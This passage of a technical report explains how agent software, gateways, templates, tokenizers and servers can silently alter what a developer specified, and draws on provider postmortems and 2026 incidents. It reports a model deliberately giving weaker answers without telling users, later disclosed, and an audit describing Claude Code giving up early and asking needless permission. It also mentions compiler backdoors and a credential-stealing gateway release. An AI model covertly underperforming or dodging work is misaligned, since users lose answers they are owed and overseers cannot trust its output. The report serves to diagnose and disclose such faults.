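# Checking that AI systems execute what their developers specified

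## From what a developer writes to what a machine runs

Software that uses a language model passes a developer's instructions through a chain of other programs before anything runs. These programs may add text, remove it, or translate it into another form. Most of these changes are necessary because a model cannot take a list of messages as input and a chip cannot run a mathematical description of a model. But a few change what the instructions mean, and the developer may not be notified. Checking that AI systems execute what their developers specified means finding such changes or showing that none occurred.

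The *specification* is whatever the developer wrote or selected: messages, tool definitions, the name of a model, settings, source code or a model file. The *executed form* is what ran: the tokens (numbered units of text) the model received, the model and settings in force, and the commands a computer carried out. A *layer* is any piece of software between the two that reads, and may rewrite, what passes through it. A *silent alteration* is a change of meaning that a layer makes without raising an error, giving a warning or notifying the developer.

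A user's request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows where the layers are: "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes what the software does with this request in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

### The agent program

Codex is an *agent program*, software that builds a model's prompts, keeps its history and carries out its tool calls. A *tool call* is structured model output that specifies a function or command, with arguments, for the agent program to run.

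Codex puts up to four messages before the user's seven words. The first describes the sandbox (which folders the shell tool may write to and whether it may use the network) and when the model should ask permission. The second contains the standing instructions from the configuration file, if there are any, and the third contains further user instructions that Codex gathers from several places. The last gives the current folder and the type of shell. Codex also attaches a definition of every available tool and a set of base instructions. It uses the base instructions that ship with the program, which differ from model to model, unless the configuration file names a replacement.

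All of this happens on the user's machine in open-source code, so a developer can read the complete request before sending it. When a provider hosts the model, every later step is less open to inspection.

Codex sends the whole history again after every tool call. If the user changes folder or permissions halfway through, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one, because the server can reuse earlier computation only when the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. An early version listed tools from external servers in an inconsistent order, and the defect was easier to see because it prevented this reuse.

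### The router and the provider's server

Codex can send its request to any server with a compatible interface. Some developers point it to a *router* (or gateway), a service that forwards requests and responses between the client and the model provider and can read them in plain text.

A router mainly chooses which provider runs the model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service compares providers on price, speed, rate limits, reliability and whether their tool calls are well formed. It then picks one at random, with weights that favour the better ones, and tries another if the request fails. Providers can differ in quantization, the number of bits they use to store each of the model's numbers. The router restricts quantization only if the developer asks it to.

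Settings can disappear at this point. An earlier version of OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* stated that a provider that does not support a setting can still receive the request and will ignore any settings it does not recognise. The require_parameters option prevents this but is off by default. So a developer who asked for a fixed output format might get free text and no error message.

LiteLLM, a gateway that developers can run themselves, has the opposite default. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, it raises an exception for any unsupported setting, unless the operator configures it to remove such settings silently. The operator can also remove individual fields from a request, and one documented use is to remove the example inputs from tool definitions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, those examples go into the prompt beside the tool's description to show the model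 what a correct call looks like. The tool's author may not know that the operator has removed them.

A request can lose parts of a long prompt, as well as settings, before it reaches the model. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes a plugin that removes or shortens messages from the middle of a prompt until the rest fits the model. Without the plugin, a request that is too long fails with an error. The plugin is on by default for every endpoint with a context length of 8,192 tokens or less. When it is on, the router will consider models with room for only half the tokens the request needs. The model could therefore miss a rule that the developer stated in the middle of a long conversation.

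The provider's server also adds to what the developer sends. OpenAI's server supplies a system message and sets the order of that message, the tool definitions and the instructions. The client controls the content of the tools and instructions but, as Bolin notes, not of the system message. Anthropic's server builds a system prompt that puts some framing text and the tool definitions before the developer's own system prompt. If the developer sets an option that forces the model to use a tool, the server also writes the start of the model's reply, so the model gives no explanation before the call even if the developer's messages ask for one. Anthropic documents this, so developers who have read the page can expect it, but one part of their specification still overrides another.

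When a developer leaves a setting blank, the server fills it in. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, by default takes several sampling settings from a file the model's creator published with the model. The same request to the same model can therefore run under different settings on two servers, depending on a launch option that only the operator sees. A provider can also screen requests or replies with a safety classifier and choose which version of a model runs under a given name. On a hosted service, the developer learns of those decisions only if the provider reports them.

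### From messages to tokens

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, so the list of messages must be converted into one. A *chat template* first turns the list into a single string, adding role markers in the format the model was trained on. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and converts them to numbers. *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, compares two models that share a base model but need different markers. Using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance.

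Templates can add a lot of text to what the developer wrote. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints the tokens for a two-message conversation, the question "What's 2+2?" and the answer "4.", formatted with a small Qwen model's template. Only nine of the 40 tokens encode the text of the two messages. The first 21 are a system message that the developer did not write, which identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. The rest are role names, separators and markers.

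A template can also leave out something the model needs. Many models expect the prompt to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. vLLM's debugging account, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, lists this omission among three mismatches between the vLLM server and the template of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It reports that the server successfully parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls.

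Smaller differences are harder to spot. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* works through one that involves a single newline. A training framework called Axolotl builds its prompts by joining lists of tokens. It encodes the text "Ok" with a newline after it, encodes the marker that opens the next message, and joins the two lists:

[6504, 13, 32001]

Here 6504 is "Ok", 13 is the newline and 32001 is the marker. A server that later runs the model joins the *text* first and encodes the result in one go. The server's text still contains the newline, so on the screen the prompt looks right. Its tokens are:

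[6504, 32001]

The tokenizer has dropped the newline directly before the marker. The server's text still matches the training text, but the model learned from a pattern of three tokens and now receives two. A developer can see the loss only by turning the server's tokens back into text, which hamel.dev recommends doing immediately before the tokens enter the model. The example does not measure how much the missing newline reduces quality.

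Reading decoded text does not catch everything either, because different token sequences can decode to the same string. In a second example on the same page, one program encodes the opening bracket of a role marker as token 518 and another as token 29961, but both tokens print as a square bracket when decoded singly. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes the same problem with an ordinary word, "HAVING", which a model may generate as H and AVING but a tokenizer may later split into HAV and ING.

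A doubled start-of-sequence token is a common mistake of this kind. Many models expect one such token at the beginning of the input. The template usually writes it, and some tokenizers add one as well, so a developer who applies the template first and tokenizes in a separate step can end up with two. Hugging Face warns that the duplicate hurts performance and advises doing both steps in one call. The defaults in vLLM 0.9.2 allowed the same mistake. The server added special tokens to plain text requests but not to chat requests, where the template supplies them. A developer who rendered the template by hand and sent the result as plain text would therefore get a second token without warning.

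Some models no longer have a string to inspect. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, explains that a Python program builds Kimi K3's token sequence directly from the messages. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact token numbers of both prompt and reply on request, so developers can see the result of this step if their server offers the option.

### From tokens to a command

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each score comes out of a very large number of multiplications and additions, which a *model compiler*, software that turns a model's description into faster machine instructions for a particular chip, may merge or put in another order. In ordinary arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference. With the rounded numbers that computers use, it does. Take 32-bit floating-point numbers:

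(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits of precision, so near 100 million, representable numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and the 1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

The effect does not need such extreme numbers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers, which should cancel to zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all of them tiny. In practice, the same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where the server always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together, which can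 change the order of the additions within each request. The server gives the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot see which other requests are being processed alongside their own.

Most of these differences don't change the reply. They matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, because rounding can then determine which ranks higher, and every later token depends on the one chosen. Above temperature zero, the server draws each token at random according to its probability, so two runs may differ even if every layer worked correctly.

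The output tokens become text again, and a parser searches that text for a tool call. In the Codex example, the call is for the shell command that prints README.md. According to vLLM, some parsers correct broken JSON, the notation in which tool calls usually arrive, which hides the model's error from anyone who reads the parsed result. Agent programs make repairs too. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) describes a hook in the coding agent opencode that can rewrite the tool name Bash as bash, or synthesize an invalid tool call.

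Such repairs also change what the model reads next. In another case from Prime Intellect, a model wrote the value `false`, the parser stored it as a Python boolean, and the template wrote it as `False` on the next turn. The command still runs correctly, but the history now contains a token that the model never produced, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the run or train on it.

Finally, the agent program executes the command, adds the output to the history and queries the model again, until the model produces a closing message instead of another call. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so tools from external servers have to enforce their own limits. The developer can log all of this, but part of the model's reasoning comes back encrypted, so the program can store and return it but not read it. In Bolin's example, the closing message reports that the model added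 a diagram. The model generated this text, so confirming that the file changed requires checking it on disk.

### Four grades of sameness

Whether a layer has changed anything depends on how strict the comparison is. The simplest of the four grades of comparison checks whether two texts or files are identical byte for byte. The other three compare what two versions of a model compute, and come from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of model compilers. In its notation, M is the original model, C is the compiled one and X is the set of all possible inputs; argmax picks the category with the highest score.

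| Grade | Condition | Name in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Both copies of a text, token list or file match bit for bit | (none) |
| Identical numerical outputs on all inputs | M(x) = C(x) for every x in X | Semantic equivalence |
| Identical decisions on all inputs | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in X | Decision equivalence |
| Identical decisions on the inputs tested | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite sample of X | Observable decision equivalence |

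If two versions of a model produce identical numerical outputs on all inputs, they also make identical decisions on all inputs, and therefore on any sample. Neither inference works in reverse. Chen and colleagues consider identical numerical outputs nearly impossible for a compiler to achieve, because optimization reorders floating-point operations. They introduce the weakest grade, identical decisions on a sample, because nobody can check decisions on an infinite set of inputs. Their definitions concern classifiers. For a language model at temperature zero, the categories are tokens and the decision is the next token, so two versions give the same reply only if they agree at every step. Above temperature zero, the probabilities also matter, so agreement on the top token is not enough.

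Even if two machines' prompts and model files match byte for byte, the machines may not compute equal numbers. Two servers can hold the same file, receive the same tokens and still compute slightly different scores because their batches differ in size.

A byte-for-byte comparison of prompts also covers only the conversations that someone tried. Hugging Face used one dummy conversation to test whether the templates of 19 model families leave earlier tokens unchanged when a tool's result arrives. Eighteen passed. Qwen3's template failed because it writes an empty reasoning block into the last assistant message and drops the block once another message follows. The article rightly calls its check a property test and not a proof, since it found a real defect in one template but gave good, incomplete evidence about the others.

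### Fixed rules and learned layers

Templates, tokenizers and parsers follow fixed rules, so anyone who has the rule and the input can work out the correct output and compare it with the actual output. Chat Bricks is a library that reimplements chat templates. Its documentation page *Verification & correctness* requires the text to match the output of the model's official template byte for byte, and the token numbers to match one for one. The newline example shows why comparing the text alone is not enough.

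A fixed rule lets developers predict an outcome only if they know the rule's inputs. OpenRouter chooses a provider using a published policy, but the choice depends on recent traffic and a random draw, so a developer cannot predict it from the request alone.

A *learned layer* is one whose behaviour comes from training, such as a model that rewrites prompts, summarises history or writes code. Codex uses one to replace the history with something shorter when a conversation grows too long. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that the user could read. OpenAI's server now returns a list that includes an encrypted item. OpenRouter's plugin instead cuts messages from the middle of the conversation, which is cruder, but a developer who knows the rule can work out what was removed. No rule determines what a summary should contain, so there is no correct output to compare it with.

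At any layer, there are three things to check. The first is whether the right input reached the model, which depends on the agent program, the router, the server's additions, the template and the tokenizer. The second is whether the machine ran that input unchanged, with the model and settings that the developer selected. The third is whether the parser and the agent program acted on the model's output unchanged, so that the command run on the machine was the one the model produced.

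## Incident reports of accidental changes

The company that runs a hosted model is best placed to find out why the model's answers got worse, and it sometimes publishes a postmortem, an account of what failed and how. Anthropic has published two detailed postmortems, one in September 2025 about the servers that run its Claude models, and one in April 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code, and the requests Claude Code sent to the models.

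### Misrouted requests and improbable tokens

Anthropic offers Claude through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs the models on three makes of chip. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users should get responses of the same quality on all of them. This standard is looser than requiring identical decisions, since two servers can give different answers that are equally good. In August 2025, Anthropic failed to meet this standard in three separate ways.

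On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

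About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can reach a large share of users because each user sends many. If 0.8% of requests go astray independently of one another, someone who sends 45 of them has this chance of being hit at least once:

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30

The real errors clustered by user because routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too, so some people got a run of bad replies while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting rates also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

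On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch Thai in an English answer but would probably miss a wrong English word.

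### The compiler fault

The remaining fault of August 2025 arose while Anthropic was repairing an older one. The server chooses each token by top-p sampling. It ranks the candidates by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. Claude models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, and ranking them requires coordination between the chips.

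In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where that token is the only correct choice. Engineers added a workaround for this case. In August 2025, they traced the problem to numerical precision.

The models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16. The TPU's vector processor natively uses 32 bits, so XLA, Google's compiler for these chips, can save time by converting some operations to 32 bits. A compiler option, on by default, permits this. Two operations that should have agreed on the top token could therefore work from different versions of the same probabilities.

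An invented example shows how they can disagree. The bf16 format keeps eight binary digits of precision, so the numbers it can represent between 0.25 and 0.5 are 1/512 apart.

| Precision | Token A | Token B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.4010 | 0.4003 | A first |
| 16 bits | 0.4004 | 0.4004 | Tie |

When token A is only slightly more probable than token B, an operation that uses 32 bits can rank A first while one that uses 16 bits treats them as equal and may put B first. On Anthropic's servers, such disagreements sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic concluded that this was not a compiler bug, because the compiler had used more precision than the programmer asked for, which the option's documentation allows.

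In late August, Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that removed this mismatch. Its engineers also removed the December 2024 workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had also been hiding. The bug affected approximate top-k, an operation the code used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The operation is meant to return the k highest-ranked candidates, with possible errors among the least probable. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable token.

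The bug was hard to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

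Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was no longer much slower. This fix also changes the output slightly, because tokens near the top-p threshold may now be included or excluded differently, and Anthropic advises that a few users may want to adjust their top-p setting. The compiler fault is the best-supported finding in the postmortem. Anthropic shows short programs that reproduce both the precision mismatch and the top-k bug, and it gave the top-k program to the engineers who had developed the algorithm.

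### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a later wave of complaints to the agent program. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Models | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Dialog in the product |
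| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None described |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | None described |

Reasoning effort is a setting that governs how long a model thinks before it answers. Claude Code sends a default value unless the user picks one. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a dialog. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added startup notices and a selector for the setting.

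The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. After an hour without activity, the server no longer holds the earlier computation for a session and has to process the whole history again. Anthropic meant to reduce this processing by deleting older reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, every later request in that session caused the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

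Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also kept the server from reusing its earlier computation, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than they expected.

Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. The instruction allowed up to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name that evaluation or report the results of the others, so the 3% is a poor guide to the effect on ordinary work.

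InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who objected to changing the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old one. The objection is reasonable even when the change is harmless, because a benchmark score describes a model together with its prompt.

### Why tests, reviews and staff missed them

Before each release in 2025, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer does not count mistakes the model corrected along the way.

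Rare faults are also hard to detect from average scores. An error that affects 0.8% of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. A score of 80% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so one run could not reveal the drop. A benchmark also cannot detect a routing error unless its questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since committed to running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

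Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The reports they did have were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

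Anthropic reports that the reasoning bug passed several checks in 2026, which included human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it involved Claude Code, the server interface and the model's reasoning feature together. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

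Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

In early April 2026, when Anthropic had publicly explained only the change of default, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub. It was based on Laurenzo's team's logs of 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, according to Claw Times, which draws on reporting by The Register. The average number of times Claude read code before editing fell from 6.6 to 2. The team also had a script that detected when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary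 permission. It found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day from then until the end of the month.

The complaint tied the decline to another change, an increase in the share of reasoning that Claude Code hid from users. According to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*, that share rose from 1.5% to 100% over about a week. The complaint also estimated that the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February.

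Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed this in a reply that also appears in the Hacker News discussion thread *Issue*. Cherny wrote that the change hides reasoning from the screen but does not reduce it. The logs on a user's machine no longer contain the raw reasoning after the change, so an analysis of those logs can mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a serious objection to the estimate of reasoning depth, but it does not affect the counts of reads and edits, which come from tool calls.

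Cherny named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort level fell. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant who claimed to have written the analysis said the decline had occurred with effort set to the maximum and the February feature switched off, and accused Anthropic of rationing reasoning according to load.

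The audit also calls for caution. One Hacker News commenter quoted its statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had written it by analysing its own session logs, so the counts should be checked with an ordinary script. Another suggested that the team's code had simply become harder to work on, since dozens of agents were extending it at once. Few other users could run the same comparison because, according to the audit's author, Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting.

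Anthropic's postmortem only partly supports the audit. It confirms that Claude Code got worse in March, which the company's own tests had not shown. But the changes it describes are a poor match for the audit's dates and the team's settings. The new default took effect four days before the script detected its first case, but it should not have affected a team that had set effort to the maximum. The reasoning bug was introduced on 26 March, too late to have started the decline, and the length limit came after the audit. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and nothing in its account supports the accusation of rationing. The cause of the change that Laurenzo's team recorded in early March remains unknown.

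### Accounts from other providers

OpenAI investigated Codex in October 2025 after users complained. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported several small faults rather than one large one. Codex performed slightly worse in evaluations on some older hardware, which OpenAI retired. Accuracy fell as Codex repeatedly summarised the same conversation. Some replies switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a set format. OpenAI estimated that this bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

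The team also directly compared executed forms by checking the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions, and found two extra newlines around the description of the tools. OpenAI concluded that the newlines did not affect performance. To see what customers saw, it moved all its employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Anthropic did not commit to having more of its staff use the public build until April 2026, after the reasoning bug.

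OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises the Chinese company Zhipu's account of garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models in coding tasks. The problem appeared only under heavy load and standard tests did not reproduce it, so engineers simulated live traffic until it appeared. A server keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in memory called a KV cache. Under load, the system sometimes reassigned part of this memory to a new request before it had finished writing data for the old one. In a second fault, it began computing before the stored data had finished loading. Either fault could make the model use incorrect intermediate results even when it had received the correct tokens.

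Zhipu found a warning sign in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model accept or reject the guesses. A very low acceptance rate suggested a damaged cache, and a very high rate suggested repetition. The company now stops a reply when the rate leaves its normal range.

Other disclosures are much shorter. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that the Codex team confirmed and fixed several defects affecting GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after working with users.

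These accounts give a better explanation of how faults arise than an outsider's measurements could, but the companies that run the services wrote them. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, but readers cannot check this from the postmortem. The company also chooses what to cover. For example, InfoQ notes that Reddit users had complained about Claude Code delegating tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, a complaint that the April postmortem does not address.

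These incident reports also cannot establish a failure rate for the industry. Anthropic gives the shares of requests and users affected by the routing error, but gives no such figures for the improbable tokens, the compiler fault or the three changes to Claude Code. OpenAI counts sessions instead. Most of these investigations also began with complaints, so a fault that users did not notice, or blamed on their own prompts, was unlikely to appear in a postmortem.

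OpenAI missed one Codex fault in its investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user's account with a title almost identical to OpenAI's, traces the fault to a security measure that ran before the main program started. The measure first shipped in version 0.43.0, on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's evaluations that month covered every version from 0.40 onwards but did not identify the fault. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day.

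## Incident reports of deliberate changes and compromised software

The companies behind those postmortems wanted to find and remove the faults. But a provider that changes a request on purpose, or an attacker who tampers with the software that carries it, may have a reason to hide the change. In 2026 Anthropic decided to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the people who asked, OpenAI sent some Codex requests to an older model, and attackers twice published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway.

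### Weakened answers from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners can use, but more safeguards. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) or the development of frontier language models.

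In the first version of the system card, Anthropic said it would treat requests about frontier development, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips, differently. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively instead of refusing them or passing them to another model, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The card listed three example methods for making answers less effective. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes.

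Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal values during computation to make a certain kind of behaviour more or less likely. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a server can switch them on for some requests and off for others.

A developer who could see the exact tokens that reached the model would notice a modified prompt. Steering and fine-tuning change the model's computation but not the tokens. To detect them, the developer would need an unmodified copy of the model for comparison, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

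Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations the effect could have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the share of their requests affected would be:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

Organisations that build frontier models probably send more traffic than average, which would lower the share. If they sent 1% of all traffic, the share would be 3%.

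Weakening a model in a controlled way also proved difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and behaviour that looked like distress in Mythos 5. The version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

### The argument over hidden safeguards

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would be using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

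Others objected mainly to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned".

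Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method, and the experiment fails. The researcher can't tell from the failure alone whether the idea is wrong, the model made an ordinary mistake, or a safeguard weakened the code. Asking again may not help, because the classifier is likely to flag the same request again, making the failure look reproducible. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not the individual cases, so researchers also had reason to doubt answers that the safeguard had not changed.

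Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives". The argument has some merit, because someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until the refusal goes away, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may not realise there is a safeguard to get around.

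However, hiding a safeguard makes its mistakes harder to find. Developers cannot report false positives they cannot see, so the claim that there were very few rests on Anthropic's own testing.

Visible safeguards can also lower benchmark scores. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding and command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ran into a safety refusal, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 averaged 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. An outside tester could count those refusals and allow for them. If the safeguard were hidden, the tester would see only a lower score and would probably blame the model. A visible safeguard's mistakes are also easier to spot. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, which Understanding AI's writer could see at once. The same question later got a normal answer.

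Late that same day, 10 June, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on 11 June. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal by default, with a reason and a category. They can instead have the server send the request to another model, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always switch models and log an event each time.

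Anthropic therefore kept the restriction on frontier development but stopped concealing it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the hidden version a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic had hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. The original system card contradicts both statements. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed the restriction and wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. According to the same passage, the new safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible from the start, and only the one for frontier development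 was hidden.

### Rerouted requests in Codex

OpenAI was already switching models for some Codex users four months earlier. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used automated classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

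On 12 February 2026, a user with a paid Codex plan posted about the switch on Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the server's record of a completed response listed the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

At the time of OpenAI's explanation, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message when the server rerouted a request. OpenAI promised to add the message to all its clients within days. Until then, most users could learn that a request had been rerouted only from their request logs, which few people read unless they suspect a problem.

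OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers might flag legitimate security work, or work unrelated to security, but gave no figure for either. It was checking whole accounts and planned to check individual requests in most cases later, so a developer whose account was under suspicion could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated work.

Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. The Hacker News user had done so but reported that the rerouting came back, which is evidence that verification did not reliably restore access for at least one person. The post does not describe the user's work, so it cannot establish that the classifier made a mistake.

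The log is much stronger evidence than the user's impression that the model felt different. It came from OpenAI's server, and OpenAI's own documentation explains it. But it was useful only because the server reported the model that actually answered. If the server had repeated the requested name instead, the log would have looked normal. A log like this would also have been little help in detecting Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which altered how a model answered without switching to another one.

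### Stolen credentials in LiteLLM

A gateway such as LiteLLM often stores access keys for several model providers. Developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where attackers uploaded two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on 24 March 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted what it found, and sent it to an internet address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

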